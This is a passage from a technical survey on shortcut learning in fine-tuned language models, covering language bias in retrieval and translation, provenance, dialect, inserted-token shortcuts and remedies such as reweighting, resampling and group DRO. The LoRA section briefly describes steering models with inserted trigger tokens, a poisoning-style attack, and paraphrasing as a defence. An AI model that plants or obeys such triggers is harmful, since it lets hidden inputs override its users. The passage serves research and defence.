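The middle row shows a simpler alternative that penalises the distance between the vectors of a query and its translation. It made search much worse with mBERT and had little effect with XLM-R. Yang and colleagues attribute LaKDA's better results to its loss, which includes the queries' similarity to the documents, while the simpler loss uses only the queries. Both methods used translated queries, so the extra text alone cannot explain LaKDA's gains.

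Agreement remained low even with LaKDA and depended on good translations. Replacing the official Maltese titles in the training data with machine translations left search quality for Maltese queries about the same (36.2 instead of 34.9) but reduced agreement from 6.7 to 1.2.

LaKDA also targets a slightly different fault from the one in X-X. If French queries favour French speeches and German queries favour German ones, the two rankings differ and the loss is high. But a model that put English speeches first for every query would incur no loss, so a developer who uses LaKDA still has to check which languages the results come from.

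### Whether current search models still have the bias

Some recent embedding models strongly favour documents in the query's language, while others are close to neutral. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared five encoders with BM25, a keyword method that can rarely match words across languages. Multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, although it was among the better models at finding the right document. Nomic, a model of similar size, retrieved documents in different languages almost evenly. Fine-tuning XLM-R on pairs of translated sentences, or on queries with relevant documents in other languages, greatly reduced this bias, which fits the X-Y result.

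Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, measured how much the preference affects search results. They used the large version of multilingual-E5 to search a pool of passages in ten languages with 900 Chinese queries, and looked at the top 20 results for each query. On average, 17 were irrelevant Chinese passages, 0.4 were irrelevant passages in other languages, and fewer than three were relevant, even though the pool contained relevant passages in all ten languages.

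A broader comparison comes from Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*. They used a pool with every passage in 14 languages and counted what share of the relevant passages in languages other than the query's appeared in the top 20:

| Query language | multilingual-e5-large | bge-m3 | llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 89.3% |
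| Chinese | 19.5% | 81.3% | 57.2% | 86.7% |
| Vietnamese | 55.1% | 82.8% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| Hindi | 48.2% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 46.6% |

All four models did best with English queries, so a developer who tests only in English will underestimate the problem. The last model was the best of the four for English and the worst for Hindi.

A low share could also mean that a model understands Hindi poorly. Jang and colleagues also subtracted each language's average offset from the document vectors, which helps separate the two explanations because it involves no retraining and so cannot improve a model's understanding of a language. For Chinese queries, this raised multilingual-e5-large's share from 19.5% to 80.2%, so most of the shortfall there came from the language signal. For Hindi queries in gte-Qwen2, it raised the share only from 46.6% to 61.3%, so poor understanding may explain more of that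 shortfall.

These pools exaggerate the practical harm in one respect, because they contain an equally good passage in every language. Someone who sees only the Chinese passage has still found the answer. The harm is greater when the only good document is in another language. These studies also do not trace the bias of any particular model to its training batches. The results of Roy and colleagues make mixed batches a plausible cause, but pre-training could produce a similar pattern.

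The preference can return in later stages of search. Many systems pass the first results to a reranker, a slower model that reads each document together with the query. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour English and the query's language. Documents in these languages made up around 60% of those selected by one widely used model. In many systems, a generative model then writes an answer from the selected documents and cites them. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that when such models were given a relevant and an irrelevant document in different languages, their choice of citation depended on language as well as relevance.

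*Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested whether generative models cite documents in the query's language because those documents' vectors are more similar to the query's. In three open models, similarity did not reliably predict which document a model cited. Correcting the vectors in the search index may therefore leave the bias in the written answers unchanged.

### Translation into the wrong language

A multilingual translation model receives a sentence and a tag that names the language to translate into. Developers often train such models only on translations to and from English, because these are the easiest to find, and hope that the model will also translate between other languages, such as French and German. Instead, it often produces English, which researchers call off-target output.

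Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, explain it as a shortcut. In English-centred data, every French, German or Chinese sentence is paired with an English translation, so the tag matters only when the source is English. For all other sources, "follow the tag" and "write English" give the same result on every training example, so the data does not favour the first rule over the second.

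They trained two models on English, German, French, Romanian, Japanese and Chinese, using a million sentence pairs between English and each of the other five languages. One model started from random weights and the other from mBART50, which had learned to restore damaged text in 50 languages. They then tested both models on the 20 translation directions that do not involve English, and used a language identifier to measure how much of the output was in the wrong language. The share was 36.2% for the model trained from scratch and 94.8% for the pre-trained one.

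However, pre-training improved translation in the directions the models had been trained on. The average BLEU score for these directions, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 37.4 to 38.1. A developer who evaluated only these directions would have chosen the pre-trained model.

The researchers built five more datasets, each centred on a different language. Almost all off-target output was then in the new central language, which is strong evidence that the fault comes from the data rather than from a general pull towards English. The size of the fault varied widely between datasets, which the shortcut explanation does not predict. With German at the centre, off-target output rose from 8.1% without pre-training to 95.4% with it, but with Chinese it rose only from 4.3% to 21.3%.

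### What the target tag does

If the model has learned to write English whenever the source is not English, changing the tag should have little effect. Wang and colleagues gave the English-centred models French sentences with different tags and identified the language of the output:

| Tag | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% English | 100% English |
| French | 97% French, 3% English | 100% English |
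| German | 60% German, 40% English | 100% English |
| English | 100% English | 100% English |

The model trained from scratch had learned a mixture of the two rules. It defaulted to English without a tag but often followed a tag if there was one. In the pre-trained model, the tag had no effect on French sentences. Changing the tag is a counterfactual test, like translating a classifier's input, but it is cleaner because it cannot introduce a translation error.

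The learning curves show that more training on the same data made the fault worse. In the model trained from scratch, off-target output in the untrained directions fell to 20.1% after 600 steps, when its translations were still mostly gibberish. It later rose and fluctuated, ending at about 36% after 100,000 steps, while translation to and from English kept improving.

The pre-trained model changed much faster. At first it copied the source sentence, as it had learned to do in pre-training. In one example, a French sentence with a Chinese tag, the model translated into Chinese at steps 300 to 500, produced only a string of tags at step 600, and wrote English from step 700 on. Wang and colleagues suggest that copying prepared the model for the shortcut, since under both rules it can ignore the tag when the source is not English. This fits the curves, but they tested only one kind of pre-training,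 and a model pre-trained on a task that depends on the tag might behave differently.

### Dropping one direction late in training

The remedy relies on networks' tendency to forget what they are no longer trained on. The model trains on all the data for the first 90,000 steps, then only on translations out of English for the last 10,000. The source is then always English but the output can be in any of five languages, so the model has to use the tag to select the language.

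| English-centred model | Off-target output | BLEU without English | BLEU to and from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 36.2% | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| From scratch, with the late phase | 1.5% | 24.3 | 37.0 |
| Pre-trained | 94.8% | 2.9 | 38.1 |
| Pre-trained, with the late phase | 4.4% | 23.1 | 37.7 |

The remedy needs no new data and no extra training time. The models never saw a French sentence with a German translation, so they must have learned to use the tag with English sources and then applied it to others. If they had simply stopped writing English, they would often have chosen the wrong one of the other languages, and their translations into English would have collapsed. Instead, the average for the trained directions fell by only 0.4 points.

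On a larger, noisier set with 50 languages, the late phase reduced the pre-trained model's off-target output from 58.6% to 13.4%. Some "translations" in the set's source data are in the source language, which may be why more errors remained.

The late phase has to exclude all translations into English. With the pre-trained model, keeping even 0.1% of them left most of the off-target output in place, so gradually reducing their share would probably fail.

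Changing where the tag goes can also reduce off-target output. Putting only the target tag in front of the source sentence, instead of giving the source tag to the encoder and the target tag to the decoder, lowered the off-target rate to 1.8% in the model trained from scratch. The rate was still 38.0% in the pre-trained model, but adding the late phase lowered it to 5.2%. A newer method, from *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025), cut the rate from 48.4% to 4.7% in a 12-layer model.

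Generative language models that translate on request still sometimes have this fault. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), one base model wrote in the wrong language for 44% of translations between partially supervised language pairs and 65% between unsupervised ones. Fine-tuning on only the fully supervised pairs reduced these rates to 13% and 31%, and fine-tuning on all three groups eliminated the errors. Automatic scores can miss such errors. COMET, a popular quality measure, may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian, according to *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025). A language identifier can check for this with little extra computation.

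### How far the comparison with classification goes

The cause is the same as in the skewed review set, and ordinary test sets miss it for the same reason. But the audit is harder in search, because the skew arises only when the training program forms batches. A table of the training data would be identical for X-X and X-X-mono, although one model was far more biased than the other. A developer therefore has to count how often right and wrong answers share the question's language within a batch.

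The data in these experiments are also more extreme than most classification data. X-X has no right answers in another language, and English-centred data have no translations from French to German, whereas the skewed XNLI set has many counterexamples. The 94.8% figure is thus closer to what might happen when a label has no examples in one language, as with the missing human-written Italian texts, than to the loss of one to three points that Jung and van der Plas measured.

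The remedy used for translation models does not carry over directly either. Dropping the most common combinations of language and label, such as French entailment and English contradiction, late in training would leave a set with the opposite skew. The nearest equivalent would be to finish training on a balanced subset.

Translation is the least similar to classification, because language is part of the task. A sentiment classifier could in principle ignore the language of a review, but a translation model has to use some cue to select the output language. The fault is that it relies on the source sentence instead of the tag, so the repair has to train it to use the tag. Search falls between the two. Some users want only results they can read, but a developer can provide a language filter for that and still rank the results by relevance.

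## Other attributes that fine-tuned models rely on

The formula for the ideal constant holds for any non-task attribute, not only language. Researchers have found shortcuts based on the website a review comes from, the hospital where a medical note was written, the dialect of a tweet and a single inserted word. Others have worked on remedies for shortcuts based on a speaker's gender in dementia transcripts, identity mentions in toxicity data, curated personas, gender in biographies and opinions stated in maths grading.

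### The source of a text

Suppose a developer collects favourable reviews mostly from Amazon and unfavourable ones mostly from Yelp. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, imitated this by adding strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" to reviews, so that the string agreed with the label 90% of the time. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews per class, a fifth of which they kept for validation, and also trained a linear classifier on BERT's frozen vectors. In a separate experiment, they tied the label to very common words such as "and" and "the". The test sets varied how often the cue agreed with the label, and the table gives average F1 scores over five runs:

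| Agreement in the test data | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website string, BERT fine-tuned | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Website string, BERT frozen | 87.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 15.3 |
| Common words (Yelp), BERT fine-tuned | 92.9 | 81.9 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 49.2 |

The 90% column shows the scores a developer would see on held-out data with the same skew. They could mistake a score of 91.4 for good performance, even though a program that read only the string would label 90% of these reviews correctly.

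The scores fall in an almost straight line, so the model's score on each kind of review can be estimated. If it scores A on reviews where the string agrees with the label and C on counterexamples, its score on a test set with a share q of agreeing reviews is roughly qA + (1 − q)C. Solving for the two end columns gives about 98 for A and 31 for C, which predict the three middle columns to within 0.2 points. (F1 scores do not add up exactly, but with balanced classes they are close to accuracy.) The fine-tuned model therefore mislabelled more than two thirds of the counterexamples. The classifier on frozen vectors got only about 6% of them right, so it relied almost entirely on the string.

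In an ideal model, the string would add ln 9, or 2.2 nats, to the log-odds of the label it usually accompanies, and a counterexample would get the right label only if its content made that label more than 90% likely. Either BERT often assigned the right label a lower probability than that based on the content, or it relied on the string more than the string's reliability justified.

An inserted string is also a simplification. Real Amazon and Yelp reviews differ in subject, since Amazon sells goods and Yelp lists restaurants and local businesses. A model could recognise the source from the subject alone, even if the site's name were deleted.

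### The institution that wrote it

Medical datasets tend to be small, so researchers often pool notes from several hospitals. A text classifier can then learn to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia detector did. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this confounding by provenance. They studied it with notes on patients' social history from the University of Washington and from MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records. The task is to recognise drug abuse:

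| | Notes | With drug abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |

The Washington notes come from chronic pain patients and the MIMIC notes from intensive care. Ding and colleagues think the difference in shares mostly reflects how the collection's builders selected notes, so a developer would want a model to ignore it. As with the hate speech tweets, the attribute-only baseline does not reveal this skew. The mutual information is only about 0.04 bits, but the odds of drug abuse are almost three times as high in the Washington notes, a gap of 1.0 nats.

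To vary the skew, Ding and colleagues used the ratio

α = P(drug abuse | MIMIC) / P(drug abuse | Washington)

They trained on 2,000 notes with α = 0.4, then tested on sets of 500 notes with α as high as 10, keeping the overall share of positive notes and the mix of hospitals the same as in training. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if a classifier ranks every positive note above every negative one. The AUPRC of a simple classifier based on which words a note contains ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, and was lowest when the positive notes came mostly from MIMIC.

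To remove the hospital's influence, they trained another version of the classifier that also received the hospital as an input, then averaged its predictions for each note over both hospitals. This version's score stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. It did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier when the test data were skewed in the same direction as the training data, but more strongly.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the same change in skew affected a classifier's score about half as much with Llama 2 vectors as with vectors from Sentence-BERT, a much smaller encoder. But the classifier using Llama 2 vectors was only slightly steadier than one using plain word lists. All these classifiers used frozen vectors, so the experiments show that a classifier can use the hospital as a cue,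 but not how fine-tuning affects that use.

Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to fine-tuning in *When Prompts Interact*. They adapted GPT-2 by prompt tuning, which trains a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They gave five datasets the same artificial skew, with a label ratio of 5 or 0.2 between two groups of texts. With balanced totals, 83% of the texts are positive in one group and 17% in the other, close to the 80–20 split in the example of French and English reviews.

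The same skew affected results on hate speech much more than on Amazon reviews. With the most basic method tested, which already corrects for the group, each tenfold change in the ratio changed AUPRC by only 0.01 to 0.02 on Amazon reviews, but by 0.28 to 0.29 on hate speech. The model ranked Amazon reviews almost perfectly (AUPRC of 0.95 or more) even when the test skew was the reverse of the training skew, which suggests that their content leaves little doubt about the label. A constant shift in the log-odds changes far fewer decisions in such a task than in a harder one, so a developer cannot judge the likely harm from the skew alone.

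Two more recent clinical studies look for reliance on irrelevant details, though neither compares hospitals. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, fine-tuned ClinicalBERT to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's activations with only a few of its thousands of features at a time, so that a feature often has a recognisable meaning. A language model then interpreted each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. If it classified a feature in three separate runs as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality, Mu and Chen subtracted that feature from the activations during fine-tuning.

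In one version, this raised AUPRC from 0.231 to 0.246, where random ranking would score about 0.04. Blocking the same number of mortality-related features lowered it. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training raised it almost as much, to 0.245, although deletion worked less well in other versions. All the notes came from one institution, and the test notes had the same formatting habits as the training notes, so a shortcut in the sense used here should have helped on this test. The improvement may therefore mean that ClinicalBERT had overfitted to accidental patterns in the formatting, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do at another hospital.

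*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 whether discharge summaries documented each of 16 diseases, and changed only a gender word in the prompt. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. Nobody had fine-tuned this model on skewed diagnoses, so any association with gender must come from its earlier training. Some answers may also have changed because the model is sensitive to wording in general, and swapping an unrelated word would help to measure this.

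Fine-tuning on the task can make a model less sensitive to non-task attributes. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* reports that adding demographic descriptions to sentences changed the predictions of both fine-tuned classifiers and ChatGPT, but the fine-tuned classifiers were significantly more robust.

### Dialect

The best-known case outside multilingual data concerns African American English (AAE). *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of AAE correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used tweet datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE.

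Part of the problem was in the labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in AAE. Some of the labels are wrong, and more often for one dialect, whereas in the French and English reviews each label is correct and only the mix is skewed. Equalising the label mix would not correct the wrong labels, and a model that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score higher on a test set they had labelled.

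Later work supports this. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several existing methods for making models ignore such cues and found that they did little to prevent biased predictions. Correcting the labels with the help of automatic translations out of AAE worked better. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) examined which features of AAE were responsible. Removing profanity reduced the share of tweets flagged as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%, but much of the effect remained.

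### A single inserted token

A shortcut can also depend on a single token. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all the weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a change to each chosen weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the inner dimension these two matrices share. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

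In the simplest experiment, they put one date at a random position in every training text of one class, then put a date in all 25,000 test texts:

| | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date tied to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date tied to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One token was therefore enough to decide about 98% of the predictions. The training data had no counterexamples, so this result is more like the one for Spanish code against English prose than the one for the skewed XNLI set.

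The researchers also inserted tokens into only some of the texts of one class. If half of those texts contain a date and no text of the other class does, the ideal constant for a date is still infinite. The absence of a date is also informative, because it is twice as common in the other class, and it adds ln 2, or 0.7 nats, in that class's favour. Deleting the dates from incoming texts would therefore stop anyone from using them to steer the model, but would leave the model leaning towards the other class.

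With a single token per text, models of higher rank relied on it more. Under heavier insertion, where the tokens made up 10% of a text's length in half of one class, the effect of rank seemed to reverse. The table shows how many points of accuracy the tokens added on test data with the same insertions, compared with clean test data:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
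| 22-million-parameter model, film reviews, 500 steps | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Same model, 30,000 steps | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 22-million-parameter model, CommonsenseQA | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank protects against heavy insertion. But after 500 steps, the rank-1 model may simply have learned too little about the reviews' content to classify them without the tokens, since most of the difference between ranks disappears with more training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rank made almost no difference to the small model. Tokens cannot add much accuracy for a model that already gets nearly everything right, so Llama's small gaps do not prove that it ignored them. Mistral Small, a larger model with 24 billion parameters, still gained 12.3 points.

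These comparisons are only between LoRA ranks, so they do not establish that LoRA is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues' BERT model also learned to rely on an inserted string. Leftover markup, dates or templates can become shortcuts with either method.

### Supervised and preference training

Generative models usually go through further training that teaches them which answers people want. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

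- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a good answer token by token.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less.

They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent across the three models as the pattern went from 10% to 90%:

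| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Same: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Same: the answer is never early in the document | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Same: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
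| Maths: good solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Writing task: tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On two other writing tasks, average accuracy stayed below 14% throughout, so they reveal little.

The two largest losses, 36 and 12 points, both came from SFT on questions about documents. The larger one is hardly a shortcut on a non-task attribute, because a model trained mostly on examples where "no answer" is the right response learns to give it. The position of the answer in the document is a better example, and only SFT lost much there. Added words and dates did no visible harm under any method, but the models may still have learned from them. A model can learn to put a date in every answer and still get the facts right, so accuracy would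 not reveal the habit, whereas a shortcut in classification changes the label itself.

DPO and KTO look more robust than SFT, but they also trained the models less. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high. Scores on document questions after DPO and KTO stayed near 30% in almost every condition, as expected if training had changed the models little. The results are therefore weak evidence that choosing DPO or KTO would protect against a shortcut.

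### How these attributes compare with language

The attributes differ in three ways that matter for finding and repairing a shortcut:

| Attribute | How much of the text carries it | How reliably a developer can tag it | How cleanly a developer can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Nearly every word | Well, except in short texts and close languages | By translation, which can change the meaning |
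| Website or hospital | From one header to the whole style and subject | Very well, if the collector recorded it | Easily for headers, hardly at all for style and subject |
| Dialect | Some words, spellings and grammar | Poorly, since dialects shade into each other | By rewriting, which can change the tone |
| Inserted token | One token | Perfectly, once someone has noticed it | By deleting it |

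Which tests work depends partly on how much of the text carries the attribute. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs tokens against each other, was more concentrated in texts with inserted tokens, and they propose this as a warning sign. A language shortcut may not concentrate attention in this way, because its evidence is spread thinly over the whole text, as the SHAP values showed.

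Paraphrasing the texts reduced the success rate of attempts to steer a model with inserted tokens from 50.1% to 18.8%, mostly because the paraphrasing models dropped markup and stray punctuation. They tended to keep dates and names, which look like part of the content. A paraphrase in the same language would not remove a language shortcut.

Tagging matters most for remedies that treat each cell separately. The hospital or website a text came from is easier to tag than its language, because the tag comes with the data. Dialect is harder to tag, and a remedy based on unreliable tags will tend to fall short.

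Deleting a token or swapping a gender word leaves the rest of the text identical, so developers don't need to control for translation errors when the model's predictions shift consistently in one direction. Source and dialect often can't be changed without changing something else in the text. In those cases, developers have to rely on test sets with a different label mix, as Ding and colleagues did.

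That kind of test is the most useful thing to apply to language. A developer can build several test sets instead of one balanced set, with label mixes ranging from the training skew through balance to the reverse skew, and plot the score against the label mix. A slope shows how much accuracy the model would lose if the mix changed, and a flat line means that the model does not depend on the attribute. The size of the loss for another attribute can't be applied to language. BERT scored 37.8 when the link between the inserted website string and the label was reversed, but the training data linked that string to the label far more strongly than the XNLI mix links French to entailment.

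## Changing the training data, the loss or the prompt

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on language can retrain it so that the language no longer helps to predict the label. The methods that require the least work keep the existing examples and give some more weight than others. If some combinations of language and label are missing, the developer has to add examples of them. Describing the task in the prompt can also help with a generative model.

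### Weighting labels within each language

Ordinary class weights, which count rarer labels more heavily in the loss, would all be 1 in the skewed XNLI set because its label totals are equal. Jung and van der Plas therefore compute the weights separately for each language:

w = n_l / (C × n_cl)

Here n_l is the number of training examples in language l, n_cl is the number of those with label c, and C is the number of labels. Half of the French pairs are entailments, so a French entailment gets a weight of 1 / (3 × 0.5), or 0.67. A neutral French pair gets 1 and a French contradiction gets 2. In English, the weights for entailment and contradiction are swapped.

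French entailments are three times as common as French contradictions, but each contradiction now counts three times as much, so the two labels have the same total weight. This removes the ln 3 nats that French adds towards entailment in an ideal model. The method requires only a language tag for each training text, and the finished model works without tags.

It recovered part of the lost accuracy in all four of their comparisons:

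| | Balanced data | Skewed data | Skewed data with weights | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 81.0% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 44% |
| mBERT, reviews | 58.0% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 54% |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 82.9% | 81.2% | 82.8% | 94% |
| XLM-R, reviews | 59.6% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 80% |

The shares in the last column are rough because the gains are only about two or three test-set standard errors and each number comes from a single training run. All four comparisons show a gain, so the weights probably help, but this doesn't make it likely that they help XLM-R more than mBERT.

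The weights also made it harder for a probe to identify the language from the summary vector in seven of eight comparisons. In mBERT trained on XNLI, for example, the probe's accuracy on the task's own texts fell from 92.8% to 58.5%, slightly below the balanced model's 61.5%. The exception was XLM-R on the reviews, where the probe's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.2% even though the model recovered most of its lost accuracy on the task. On Wikipedia text, the probe's accuracy for the same model fell from 74.4% to 50.3%. The rise on the reviews may be chance, or the model may have encoded the language without using it to choose a label.

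In the weighted model, SHAP values stayed close to zero for tokens that were irrelevant in the balanced model. Informative tokens still contributed less than in the balanced model, even though the effect of language had nearly disappeared. This fits the suspicion that part of the drop would appear between any two training runs.

The skewed validation set may have made weighting the training loss less effective. If Jung and van der Plas did not also weight the validation loss, that loss favoured checkpoints that predicted labels from the language of the text.

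The formula also gives every label the same total weight within each language, which removes any real difference in how common the labels are. In the Twitter corpus, 33% of all tweets are hate speech, but after weighting they would count for half. An ideal model would then overestimate the log-odds of "hateful" by about 0.7 nats in every language. To avoid this, a developer can multiply each weight by C and by the label's overall share of the data. A hateful tweet then has a weight of 0.83 in Spanish and 3.7 in Polish, and hate speech makes up 33% of the weighted data in both languages.

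### What weights do to small and empty cells

Weights cannot replace missing examples. The data for detecting machine-written text has no human-written Italian, so the formula divides by zero for that group. It gives the machine-written Italian texts a weight of 0.5, which halves their influence, but all the Italian in training would still be machine-written.

The German data has 231 human-written texts and 4,462 machine-written ones. Each human-written text gets a weight of 10.2, so a single mislabelled or unusual one counts as much as ten. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the 4,693 German texts carry about as much information as 880 equally weighted texts. By the same formula, weighting reduces the information in the French half of the skewed XNLI set by only 18%.

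Large weights also make the model more likely to memorise examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, and an image model on photographs of celebrities. They either gave the rarer label more weight in the loss or sampled it more often. In both datasets, accuracy in the weakest cell fell sharply during training and ended up no better than without balancing. They think the models overfitted to the smallest cell of the rarer label, whose examples count most heavily.

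They balanced labels rather than cells and trained for longer than usual, but memorisation is probably a danger for any heavily weighted cell. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse. A developer who uses weights should therefore train briefly and track accuracy in the smallest cells.

### Resampling

Instead of weighting the loss, a developer can change how often each example appears in training. Upsampling draws examples from rare combinations of language and label more often, which on average has the same effect as weighting them. Downsampling discards examples from common combinations before training. If a language has very few examples of one label, downsampling leaves little data, and upsampling repeats the same few texts many times.

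Matching the label mix across languages is enough to break the link between language and label, even if cell sizes differ. One way is to keep equal numbers of each label within each language. In the dementia corpus, this would leave 1,359 of the 3,389 transcripts, while making all twelve cells equal would leave 612, because the smallest cell has 51. The skewed XNLI set would keep half its pairs either way.

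Balancing only the label totals can make matters worse. Cutting every diagnosis in the dementia corpus to the size of the rarest, mild impairment, would leave about 26 of the 87 transcripts from healthy Greek speakers. Those transcripts are the counterexamples that keep a model from treating Greek as a sign of Alzheimer's. Language and diagnosis would still be as strongly linked as before. LaBonte and colleagues saw this kind of harm in a dataset of bird photographs, where discarding examples of the common label also shrank a rare group with that label.

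They also propose discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. For the German texts, a developer could keep 1,000 of the machine texts and draw each human text about four times as often as each machine text, instead of 19 times. In their tests, which balanced label totals, this combination beat both downsampling alone and upsampling alone on two of three datasets. On the third, downsampling alone was better.

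### Training on the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss in the worst cell:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in cell g. The training program keeps a weight for each cell. When a cell's loss is high, the program increases that cell's weight, rescales all the cell weights so that they add up to one, and then updates the model with the new weights. On the skewed XNLI set, French contradictions and English entailments would probably gain weight, because a model that uses the language does worst on them.

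Group DRO fails if the model fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every cell and there is nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this with BERT on MNLI, which they divided into six cells by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation. When they trained to convergence, worst-group accuracy (the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst) was 66.4% for group DRO and 65.7% for ordinary training. When they stopped training early, it was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training.

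*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with simpler methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT. The figures from Sagawa and colleagues come from a wider search over training settings than the figures above.

| | MNLI, Sagawa and colleagues | MNLI, Idrissi and colleagues | CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues |
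|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Upsampling to equal cells | 64.8% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Downsampling to equal cells | – | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The simple methods did at least as well as group DRO on CivilComments, but group DRO was far better on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the negation cue affects only a small part of MNLI, about 7% of the pairs by their counts. The smallest cell has 1,521 pairs, so cutting every cell to that size leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. That discards a lot of data to remove a cue that most pairs lack.

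Every text has a language, so a language skew should behave more like a skew between sources, such as hospitals. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared methods on three skews of this kind. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label, the same split as in the example of French and English reviews. The test data had the opposite skew. These are worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

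| | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |

The two resampling methods had the highest averages of the 18 methods compared. Most of the more complex methods gained little over ordinary training. Choosing a better checkpoint from ordinary training was no substitute for resampling, because no checkpoint did nearly as well on the reversed skew as on the original.

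These worst-group scores changed steadily when Tan and colleagues varied the label mix of the test data. Accuracy within a cell does not depend on how many test examples the cell has, so their groups are probably broader than cells, for instance whole sources, and their scores are comparable only with each other.

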